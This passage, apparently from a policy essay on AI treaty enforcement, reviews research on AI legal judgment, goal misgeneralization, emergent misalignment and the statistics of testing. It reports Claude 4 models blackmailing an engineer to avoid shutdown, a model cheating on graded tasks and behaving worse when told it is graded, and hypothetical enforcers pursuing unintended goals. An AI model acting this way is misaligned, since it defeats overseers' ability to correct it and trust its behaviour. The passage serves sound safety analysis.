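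That figure makes the models look worse for this purpose than they were. Most were small or had received little training beyond predicting text, and one wording contained a double negative that people also find hard. GPT-4, the most advanced model, gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. Its judgments could still differ sharply from those of ordinary readers. In one dispute, a sculptor's cracked bathtub had leaked paint through her floor, and her insurance policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of the people surveyed did.

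Human judges are not very consistent either. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* compared sentences from GPT, Gemini and Claude with those of 123 retired judges in two fictional criminal cases, and the models' sentences varied much less. This consistency is an advantage, although the study compared the dispositions of 123 people with those of only three models. It also carries a risk, because a single AI enforcer would apply any unwelcome leaning in every dispute for as long as the treaty lasted, whereas a court with many judges spreads that risk.

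### Sympathy and assigned roles

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that earlier researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The versions differed in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The defendant's character influenced the judges more than precedent did. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored the defendant's character, as law students had done in the same experiment.

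A state that expects little sympathy from the other side's engineers might welcome this result. But what should count as irrelevant is harder to agree on in a treaty dispute than in a criminal appeal. If the leader's hospitals are under attack, one government will call that a reason to excuse the 5,000 agents and the other an appeal to sympathy.

The leaning was also hard to change by instruction. In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran (2025) report that they asked the model to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to take sympathy into account. Its answers acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant. Governments that found their enforcer too rigid might therefore have to retrain it, and would then need to assess its new disposition.

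Other irrelevant details do change models' answers. When the contract experiment told models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 advised breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21.0 points less often, while GPT-5 advised it every time in both conditions. In NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They varied less than human jurors and were slower to convict, but showed the same psychological biases. An enforcer would read long submissions from skilled lawyers on both sides, who would have good reason to look for such effects.

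### Legal skill and what it leaves open

A model that can state the right legal method may not be following it. In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) questioned ChatGPT and Meta AI about customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. ChatGPT said it looked for consistent state practice and for evidence that states felt legally obliged, which is the textbook method, but the sources it gave did not support this description. When Deeks and Hollis asked for evidence of the views of several African, Asian and Latin American states on one rule, ChatGPT gave a single report about violence against sexual minorities in Africa. It also listed Australia among the states that had objected to Peru's claim to a territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, but withdrew that statement when pressed.

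Deeks and Hollis conclude that ChatGPT simulates the analysis without examining the evidence, and they quote its explanation that it predicts likely words. The failed citations are better evidence for this conclusion, since the explanation was itself a product of that prediction. These were informal conversations with older models, and an enforcer would be given the treaty and the record. But the gap between stated and actual method would still matter, because training an enforcer to recite the Vienna rules perfectly would not show the rival how it applies them, especially as a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

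The same conversations also showed ability. ChatGPT drafted a treaty keeping AI out of nuclear command in seconds, and the draft contained nearly everything Deeks and Hollis would have expected. ChatGPT also interpreted "national origin" in the convention on racial discrimination the same way the International Court of Justice had. On another treaty, it disagreed with the US Supreme Court, which had counted an airline's refusal to help a sick passenger as an "accident". ChatGPT answered that neither ordinary people nor the states that joined the treaty would have understood the word that way.

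More recent results further suggest that models are competent, and *Treaty-Following AI* relies on advanced models' growing legal abilities to argue that its design is becoming feasible. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. In one experiment, human judges and AI models had to decide which jurisdiction's law governed a complicated dispute. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. Posner was not wholly reassured, because law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked whether anyone would want students as judges.

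Some of the older findings therefore apply to current systems better than others. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models that are now several generations old, so figures like 43% are a poor guide to how often a current system would change its answer. Errors caused by a stray "not" in the question should also become rarer as models improve. The differences in leaning are likely to last longer, because they don't depend on mistakes. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did the same sum correctly and gave opposite advice. Greater skill helps a system find the defensible readings of a rule, but when there are several, two highly skilled systems can still choose differently. This supports the second premise in the cases that matter to the rival, but the premise is much weaker where the treaty has a rule that a careful reader can simply apply.

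### Fixed settings and majority votes

Engineers could remove much of the instability. The parties could set the temperature to zero, run the enforcer on sealed machines that always do their arithmetic in the same order, and write the wording of each question into the treaty. Alternatively, they could run every case many times and adopt the majority answer. If a single run finds a breach with probability 0.7, a majority of 21 independent runs will find one about 97% of the time. In a closer case, with a probability of 0.52, a majority of 21 will find a breach only about 57% of the time, and reaching 97% would take more than 2,000 runs.

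These measures would make rulings repeatable, which is useful because neither government could resubmit a case until it won. But a repeatable ruling can still surprise the rival. Although fixed settings give D a single value for each input, the rival would not know that value for a crisis that hasn't happened yet. Similarly, a vote shows which answer the system favours only after someone submits the case.

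The parties would also have to decide which settings to fix. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) re-examined experiments by lawyers who favour using language models to interpret legal texts, and found that small changes to the model, its settings or the question could reverse the outcome of a case. The paper also separates the reliability of a method from whether it measures the right thing. A huge, careful survey of people who buy breakfast cereal would give a stable figure for the temperature of the sun, but it would measure only what those people believe. Similarly, an enforcer could return the same ruling 1,000 times and both governments could still reject it.

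A panel of models from different companies may be no safer than repeated runs of one. In the appeals-court experiment, the three models agreed with one another on 70% to 79% of answers but with the courts on only 46% to 54%. The summaries may have favoured one side, or similar training may have given the models similar leanings, which a vote could not cancel. Where their leanings differ, the choice of members can decide the result. If GPT-5, Gemini Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 voted independently at the rates Rizner reports, the panel would advise breach about 72% of the time. Replacing GPT-5 and Gemini Pro with two more copies of Claude Opus 4.1 would lower that to below 1%.

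## Goal misgeneralization and why good results in training leave the learned goal uncertain

Governments that dislike how an enforcer leans can train it further on disputes whose rulings they have agreed. But a system may give every agreed ruling and still have learned something its trainers did not intend. The third premise of the argument for doubt is that good results on the foreseen cases are consistent with several dispositions. Counting the possible combinations of rulings is almost enough to establish this, but it doesn't show which dispositions training is likely to produce. Experiments with game-playing agents and language models provide some evidence about which are likely, and about how far anyone could have predicted the results.

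### Keeping the skill and losing the goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) studies how agents that learn by trial and error to earn a reward behave "out of distribution", meaning in situations that differ in kind from those in training. An agent may become incompetent there. In goal misgeneralization, it instead keeps its capabilities but pursues the wrong goal. An agent trained to maximize a reward R earns little of R in the new setting, yet it still acts capably and seems to be maximizing a different reward, R′.

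Langosco and colleagues tell the two failures apart by asking whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a "device" with fixed responses. In a small grid world, one program walked reliably to the place where its target used to be, and the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was about 7% for a program that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The method makes the distinction precise, but it is too demanding for large environments.

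In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea to any learning system and add the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They define a "goal" as a task that the system's behaviour can be seen as performing well, so identifying a goal doesn't require deciding whether the system wants anything.

One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always chose a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too. It avoided obstacles skilfully but collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck.

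In both papers, the feedback during training was correct. An honestly built enforcer could therefore fail in the same way, even if both governments had checked every ruling in its training set. If an enforcer lost its competence, it would miscount operations or cite articles that don't exist, and lawyers on either side would notice. A wrong goal would be harder to notice because the enforcer's rulings would still be well argued.

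### Coins, keys and chests

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels with many different layouts, but the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level.

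In training, the goals "reach the coin", "reach the wall" and "move right" had all earned the same reward. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, so it had apparently learned to move right. However, the network also contained a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were highest at the wall, so someone who had studied them would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

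Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably, and further variation improved the results again. Variation helped less in a maze experiment, where an agent that had always found its cheese in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. The researchers then varied the cheese's position over a larger and larger area around the corner, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large.

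In another game, an agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. It had learned to value keys for their own sake, rather than only as a means of opening chests.

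Shah and colleagues found something similar in a game where agents earned rewards for collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step episodes, they kept collecting shields after destroying the monsters, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters and did not make this mistake.

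Language models can fail this way too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten examples in which it asked a user for two unknown numbers and then worked out a sum. When the sum was 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering, although its instructions told it to give the answer once it knew all the variables. An enforcer might similarly learn to order an inspection before every ruling because inspections had usually helped in training. It might then order one during a crisis even though the facts were already clear.

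Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the known examples sparse, open to interpretation and harmless in themselves. Most came from games that researchers had designed to produce the failure, although the agent that followed the bot came from a project with a different purpose. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) repeated the coin experiment in another form, training language models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The models learned to choose by position. These examples show that correct feedback can produce the wrong goal, but the rival can't use them to estimate how likely this is in a system trained on thousands of treaty disputes.

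### Kripke's point about rules

The philosopher Saul Kripke described a more general version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone who has only added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the answer should be 5, because the person has always meant "quus" by "plus". Quus gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All the sums the person had done before this one fit both addition and quus.

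Kripke's sceptic goes on to argue that no fact about the person determines which rule they meant. The rival only needs to know how the enforcer will rule, not what it means by "training run", and the system's parameters determine those rulings. But any finite list of past rulings, however long, fits more than one rule for future ones.

Learning systems favour some patterns over others, a tendency called inductive bias, so the rules that fit the record are not equally likely to be learned. The intended rule may not be the favoured one. Moving right appears to have been easier to learn than going to the coin, and Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or that give more frequent feedback. A bias towards simplicity makes it unlikely that an enforcer would learn a rule like quus and change its rulings at an arbitrary number, but it may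 also favour an enforcer that merely counts operations over one that understands why the treaty limits them.

### Five goals for one enforcer

Suppose the two governments train their enforcer on 4,000 invented disputes. In a typical one, a company in peacetime does a single training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, three times the limit, and has no excuse. The agreed ruling is that this is a breach and the enforcer should cut the power. In another typical dispute, a company stops at 5 × 10^26 operations, and the agreed ruling is that there is no breach.

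At least five goals would produce the agreed rulings in nearly all such cases. But they could lead to four different outcomes when the leader's 5,000 defensive agents together use 2 × 10^27 operations during a cyberattack. Two of the goals would lead to a finding of no breach, for different reasons.

| Goal the enforcer has learned | Why it fits the training cases | Possible ruling on the 5,000 agents |
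|---|---|---|
| Serve the treaty's purpose | A single oversized run is the kind of sudden gain in capability that the limit exists to prevent | Breach. The enforcer cuts the power because the agents have become much more capable within days |
| Apply the literal text | The company's run is one process above the limit | No breach. Each agent is a separate process and uses only 4 × 10^23 operations |
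| Rule as the human graders tended to | The graders' scores decided what the system learned | Breach, but no power cut until the attack ends, because the graders gave low scores to rulings that endangered civilians |
| Keep the conflict between the states from growing | Both governments had endorsed the rulings, so neither would fight over them | No breach, because the leader is more likely than the rival to retaliate |
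| Keep the status quo | Stopping an oversized run leaves the balance of capability as it was | Breach. The enforcer cuts power only to the computers that calculate updates, so the agents keep defending but stop learning |

The details are debatable. For instance, an enforcer that served the treaty's purpose might spare the agents if the preamble also mentioned both parties' security. A trained system may also end up with a mixture of goals, like the agents that collected too many shields but did not ignore the apples.

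The goal of preventing a wider conflict should worry the rival most, even though it sounds like the purpose of a peace treaty. An enforcer with this goal would rule more favorably for whichever government seemed more dangerous, and both governments would soon learn to make threats.

The hardest goal to exclude is matching the graders' rulings. If the graders made mistakes, a system with this goal would score higher in training than one that applied the treaty correctly. More cases from the same graders wouldn't reveal the goal, because a system that had learned to predict their scores would always score well.

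### Predicting what agents prefer in new mazes

Which goal an agent learns may be predictable even when several fit its training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with agents that learned to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. They trained 12 agents on one goal each, using three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight, which added 96 agents for a total of 108.

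Next, Brown and Young put the agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one each agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including some with a colour or shape that had never appeared in training. This gave 276 pairs, each a separate test environment, and every agent made 100 attempts at each pair. Training had given the agents no basis for preferring one of two such objects over the other, so they might have chosen erratically.

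Its preferences were fairly coherent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines how often the agent prefers one object to the other. A difference of 1 means that it chooses the higher-scoring object about 73% of the time. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

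Goals learned earlier also affected what the agents valued later. An agent trained on a cross and then on a diamond still valued crosses more than it would have otherwise. When the two goals shared a feature, such as the colour red, the agent came to value that feature more, which interfered with learning to value the new one.

In a separate analysis of 298 agents, Brown and Young predicted preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, gives each colour and shape a weight, adds these weights to get an object's value, and simulates how training changes the weights. A simplified case shows how an early goal can persist. Assume that an agent notices all features equally, all weights start at zero, and training on each goal stops when the goal object is worth 4. After training on a red cross, red and cross each have a weight of 2. If the next goal is a red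 diamond, it starts with a value of 2 from red, so red and diamond only need to gain 1 each. The weights are now 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for diamond. The red cross is worth 5 and the red diamond 4, so the agent still prefers its original goal.

The full method also allows for features that an agent notices more easily or confuses with one another. It uses ten changing weights to describe networks with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young fitted it to agents trained in one stage, and it successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explained only a small part of the variation.

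These results are evidence against strict unpredictability, the view that training and past behaviour are no guide to behaviour in new situations. If an enforcer's rulings were as coherent as these preferences, the rival could learn something about the other rulings from a sample. Because early goals can persist, the rival also has a reason to ask for the whole training history. Developers would probably build an enforcer from a model they had already trained for other work, and habits from that work might survive the training on treaty disputes.

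However, treaty enforcement differs from the maze experiments in several ways. Brown and Young knew that their objects, including the new ones, differed only in colour and shape. Nobody has a complete list of the ways international crises can differ. The example treaty's drafters, for example, did not realize that it would matter whether agents share their updates. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, but an attack on a hospital may excuse a breach in one context and be irrelevant in another. Finally, the rival would be relying on one enforcer rather than comparing hundreds of agents with known histories.

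Even small changes to a maze can matter. Brown and Young's agents were guided more by shape than by colour, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with the same algorithm to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and tested a single type of network. Their predictions were wrong about one time in ten, which is a good result for a maze but would be alarming for a ruling that could shut down a country's data centres.

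### How training spreads in language models

An enforcer would have more in common with a language model than with a maze agent. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the best-known surprise in this area, called emergent misalignment. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines. In a related experiment, researchers taught a model 19th-century bird names, and it began to express 19th-century opinions about women.

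But the effects of narrow training don't always spread so widely. Astral Codex Ten compares these results with an experiment from August 2026, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on tasks that encouraged cheating. The model cheated readily on graded tasks but behaved no worse than ordinary Claude on tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too if a prompt said it would be graded. An enforcer would be graded on every dispute in training but not in a real crisis, so it might behave differently there.

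Some of the reported effects are also fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Other researchers had reported that a little further training restores good behaviour, but most of this effect disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length. Treaty lawyers choosing training cases would probably not think to check whether the rulings against one side were longer.

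In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found some predictability. They recorded a model's internal activity in response to test questions before any narrow fine-tuning, and used it to partly predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. Predictions about particular questions are closer to what the rival needs than an overall rate of bad behaviour because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out, two models with the same rate may misbehave in entirely different ways.

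Anthropic has run the most useful experiments for someone training an enforcer. Its Claude 4 models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This only reduced its rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for the decision, the rate fell to about 3%.

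Another drawback of training on dilemmas like those in the test was that it improved scores on that test without improving the results of separate audits. A very different set of examples, in which a user had an ethical problem and the assistant only gave advice, worked better. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these examples improved the test scores as much as training on 85 million tokens of the dilemmas, and the model also did better in a broader assessment.

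Governments often agree on a result for different reasons. Two delegations might both endorse a ruling against a company, one because it values the literal text and the other because it fears sudden gains in capability. If they give the enforcer only the ruling, they will be using the kind of example that worked poorly for Claude, but they will have to agree on the reasons before they can include them.

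The success of the advice examples does not show that good training usually carries over. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who had to run experiments to learn which of their methods carried over and which did not. They say they don't fully understand why the successful methods work.

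### Whether reading human law supplies the right goal

Unlike the coin agent, which knew nothing about coins before its training began, a language model has already read a great deal of law, history and moral argument. One objection is therefore that the model may already have the concept of good-faith treaty interpretation, and the training cases might only have to identify it. If so, the model would have something like the background that human judges share with the people who draft laws.

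Emergent misalignment lends it some support. As Astral Codex Ten explains, some researchers took the result as good news because it suggested that training on a few good actions might also spread, guided by the concept of goodness that models acquire from human writing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI has since found such an effect. It supplemented a model's ordinary training with a small number of conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also improved its scores in other areas.

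A model trained on human writing is therefore less likely to learn something as strange as quus or "move right". But the five goals in the table are all familiar ones. Lawyers have defended both reading for purpose and reading the literal text for centuries, and diplomats often try to avoid a wider conflict or preserve the status quo. Pretraining gives a model all of these concepts, and the training cases still have to determine which one becomes its goal. Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 had both learned from large amounts of human writing, yet they disagreed about whether the same answers complied with OpenAI's specification.

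Pretraining can also give a model unwelcome ideas. Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model tends to fall back on what it learned in pretraining, including science-fiction stories about AI. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in a scenario had another name. The researchers cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs. But OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with such documents. Their effects on general good behaviour tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason, and did not carry over to more realistic tests.

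### Whether more varied training solves the problem

If moving one coin in 50 was enough to improve the agent's goal so much, the governments could make a similar change to the enforcer's training. Two percent of 4,000 disputes is only 80 cases. Some could involve many small processes that share their results, and others an emergency. These cases would distinguish an enforcer that applies the literal text from one that serves the treaty's purpose.

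Good evidence supports this approach. Varied training corrected the agents that collected too many shields, and Kutasov and colleagues improved Claude's behaviour just by adding descriptions of software tools to ordinary conversations where the tools were of no use. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced the problems, including on tests that the agents had not used.

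But designers can vary only the dimensions they think of. The CoinRun levels already varied in layout and obstacles, which did not help because the feature that mattered, the coin's position, stayed fixed. Langosco and colleagues knew to vary the position because they had fixed it themselves. Similarly, Chen and colleagues worked on failures that other researchers had already identified and learned to measure.

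Competent developers can easily overlook a way in which training differs from use, as Anthropic did with Claude 4. Nearly all of the model's safety training examples were conversations, and almost none required it to use tools. This had been enough when people mostly used the models to chat. Kutasov and colleagues think the lack of tool-use examples was largely responsible for the blackmail. Anthropic could fix the problem after seeing the failure, but an enforcer's first failure might come during a war.

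A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, compares the problem to teaching a network to recognize forks. A new metal fork in a familiar light differs only slightly from the training examples, while a wooden fork with two prongs, seen from below through a glass table, differs much more. An unforeseen treaty crisis may also differ greatly from the enforcer's training examples, and the governments can't measure the difference in advance because they don't know which features will matter.

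More varied training could still help with dimensions that nobody considered, as the advice examples did for Claude. It gives the rival a reason to trust the enforcer more, and the rival should insist on it. But how much more trust it justifies depends on whether the training generalizes to the crisis that occurs, which the governments would have to guess.

The extra 80 cases would also need agreed rulings. A case in which the treaty's literal text conflicts with its purpose is useful for training only if the governments say which should prevail. If they left the term vague because they could not agree, the enforcer will receive no training on the disputes where its choice of goal matters most.

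## What tests can show about rulings in new situations

Before signing, the two governments can at least test the finished enforcer on new disputes and read its rulings. The fourth premise of the argument for doubt is that neither tests nor inspection would rule out the dispositions the rival would find unacceptable. Whether tests are good enough depends partly on how much assurance the rival needs.

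### How rare bad rulings must be

A ruling is "bad" here if the rival could not accept it. If every ruling is acceptable, the treaty is worth V more to the rival than having no treaty. The rival expects N unforeseen crises during the treaty's life, and each bad ruling would reduce that value by L. If the chance of a bad ruling in each crisis is p, the expected loss is N × p × L. The rival gains from relying on the enforcer only if this loss is smaller than V, so p must be below V/(N × L).

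With V = 1, N = 5 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/250, or 0.4%. The rival's loss from a bad ruling would then be fifty times the value of the treaty, which is plausible if the ruling left the country exposed in a war. At that threshold, the chance of at least one bad ruling in five crises is about 2%.

The threshold depends on these invented numbers. *Freeing Thucydides* suggests that the alternative to a treaty may be a preemptive war. In that case, V could be 10 instead of 1, and the rival could tolerate a p of 4%. Limiting the enforcer's sanctions would also raise the threshold, because it would lower L. A government that fears ruin more than it values an equally large gain would want a lower p than the formula gives.

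### What a run of clean tests proves

If the chance of a bad ruling is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no bad rulings is (1 − p)^n. When p is above roughly 3/n, that chance is below 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 750 tests without a bad ruling, the rival can say with 95% confidence that p is below 3/750, or 0.4%, which just meets the threshold. If one test produces a bad ruling, the rival needs about 1,200 tests in all to reach the same conclusion.

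Engineers have long known that testing cannot demonstrate the reliability required of some software. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft systems that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that scientific grounds support only relatively modest claims of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a later industrial safety standard also accepts that such tests can hardly demonstrate extreme reliability.

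An enforcer is easier to test than a flight control system. The rival in the example needs a failure rate below one in 250, which is far less demanding than one in a billion. The enforcer would also rule rarely, while flight software handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli concede that testers can establish extreme reliability for a slow system if they can test it much faster than it operates. For a system that receives one input a month, testing would take 16 days if each test lasted a tenth of a second.

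Someone must decide whether each of the AI's test answers is correct, which often takes longer than running the test. If lawyers for the two governments need a working day per dispute, 750 disputes will take about three years, which is less time than some arms control negotiations have taken.

Training three enforcers separately and adopting the majority ruling would not reduce the number of tests needed. If each had a 2% chance of a bad ruling, which 150 clean tests would support, and they failed independently, at least two would fail together only about 0.12% of the time, well below the threshold. But in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence predicts. Three similarly trained enforcers would probably share weaknesses too. To show that they don't fail together, the governments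 would have to run the 750 tests on the panel as a whole.

### Crises of a kind nobody tested

The rule of three assumes that the tests and the real crises are drawn at random from the same pool of cases. A rival can't draw at random from future crises, so it can only test the kinds of case that someone thinks of.

Let u be the share of real crises that are of kinds nobody tested. If n tests produce no bad rulings, they bound the chance of one at about 3/n for the tested kinds, but set no bound for the untested kinds. In the worst case, the enforcer rules badly in every crisis of an untested kind, so the bound on p, the overall chance of a bad ruling, becomes (1 − u) × 3/n + u.

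| Clean tests | No untested kinds | u = 1% | u = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 0.40% | 1.40% | 10.36% |
| 7,500 | 0.04% | 1.04% | 10.04% |
| 75,000 | 0.004% | 1.004% | 10.004% |

If one crisis in ten is of an untested kind, the bound stays above 10% however many tests the governments run. To meet the 0.4% threshold by testing alone, they would need to anticipate the kinds of crisis that make up more than 99.6% of cases. Nobody could honestly claim to do that for a treaty about a technology that changes every few months.

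Assuming that the enforcer fails in every new kind of crisis is pessimistic, because a capable system will carry over much of what it has learned, and human judges often rule sensibly on unprecedented cases. Suppose the rival thinks that the enforcer would rule badly in only a share q of the untested crises. With u at 10% and 1,500 clean tests, q must be below 2.2% to meet the threshold. Even with unlimited tests, it must be below 4%. The rival would have to support such a figure with evidence about how the enforcer's training carries over to new kinds of case, which the clean tests don't directly provide.

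### A party that chooses its crisis

Even an accurate average rate of bad rulings can understate the rival's risk, because the leader has some control over which crises occur. Suppose the enforcer makes a bad ruling that favours the leader in one kind of case out of a thousand. If crises arose at random, this would be well within the threshold. But the leader may be able to look for that kind of case and then arrange its activities to create it, for instance by splitting a training programme into 5,000 processes. The chance of a bad ruling in that dispute is then close to 100%.

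The leader would need only about 3,000 random cases for a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects one case in a thousand, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Verification makes this search easier, because each government may hold an authentic copy of the system to compare with the one in use, and the leader could run the cases on that copy.

The rival can also search for flaws and demand repairs if it finds any before signing. However, the leader probably has more computing power, and it needs only one exploitable flaw that the rival missed. The rival should therefore care more about the worst ruling the leader could bring about than about the average ruling.

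### How far behaviour reveals what an agent will do

The bound for untested kinds of crisis assumes that past rulings are no evidence about new ones, which would be too strict if the enforcer behaves coherently. Someone who knows what an agent wants and what it believes about the world can often predict what it will do in a new situation. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out the limits of such predictions in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

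They assume that the agent acts as if guided by a world model, a set of variables and causal rules by which some variables and hidden factors determine others, and that it picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to this model. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are accurate in the environment where others have observed it. These assumptions favor the observer, who is also assumed to know what the agent is trying to maximize.

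The agent's preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, according to its world model. Many world models can fit the same observations, so the observer calculates the smallest and largest gaps that any of them allows. If even the smallest gap is above zero, the agent will not take the second decision. Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" if an observer can exclude at least one decision in this way, and "strongly predictable" if only one decision remains.

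The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. Patients' responses depend partly on their blood pressure, which has two possible levels. The developers now want to use the AI for patients taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. In the original data, 40% of patients were naturally at level 1. Treatment A worked for all of these patients and B for half of them, so the level 1 patients for whom each treatment worked made up 40% of the whole population for A and 20% for B.

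The other 60% were at level 0, so the data don't show how they would respond at level 1. If A would work for all of them and B for none, A's total is 100% and B's is 20%, a gap of 0.8 in favour of A. If B would work for all of them and A for none, A's total is 40% and B's is 80%, a gap of −0.4. Both world models fit all the observations. The gap could therefore be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, and the observer can't exclude either treatment, even though A never failed at level 1 in the original data.

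In this simple setting, the observed advantage of one decision has to outweigh everything the unobserved cases might add to the other. This is possible only if the new condition was present in more than half of the observed cases. If an enforcer was trained on 4,000 disputes and 80 involved an emergency, that share would be far too small. The other 98% would provide no direct information about how the enforcer weighs an emergency, so the bounds would exclude almost nothing.

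The bounds are wide partly because they allow for every world model that fits the data, including very strange ones. Bellot and colleagues don't say that these models are equally likely, so their result doesn't show that the enforcer will behave strangely. Real systems can be more predictable than the worst case. For example, the choices that Brown and Young's maze agents made between new objects mostly followed from their earlier choices. But a rival that relies on such regularities needs knowledge of how training works, in addition to what it has observed.

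### Knowledge that narrows the bounds

Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several environments can narrow the range, provided the agent is grounded in each. This is a reason to test an enforcer on trade disputes, border incidents and cyberattacks as well as training runs. Knowledge of causes also helps. If the medical AI's world model contains no hidden factor that affects both blood pressure and the response to treatment, the patients at level 1 are a fair guide to the rest. A then works for everyone and B for half, so the AI will choose A.

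Data from the new setting can also restore some predictability. Suppose the AI moves to a hospital with older patients, 90% of whom are at level 1, but nobody knows exactly what has changed in the underlying biology. If the AI learns the 90% figure, the lower limit on its preference for A over B is −0.55. Without any such information, the limit is −1. Bellot and colleagues prove more generally that when an agent knows that some part of its environment has changed but nothing about how, an observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the agent's earlier behaviour. This case is the closest to the rival's position before signing, when the rival knows only that the next crisis will differ from the examples.

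Doubts about the agent widen the range. If its beliefs about the original patients may be slightly wrong, the limits in the medical example fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. They fall instead to −0.64 and −0.82 if the AI has learned to pursue its own notion of health, which agrees at least 90% of the time when the official measure shows health. If the relation between that notion and the official measure is unknown, both limits are −1, and past behaviour gives no information. The rival could face this last case if the enforcer has a misgeneralized goal.

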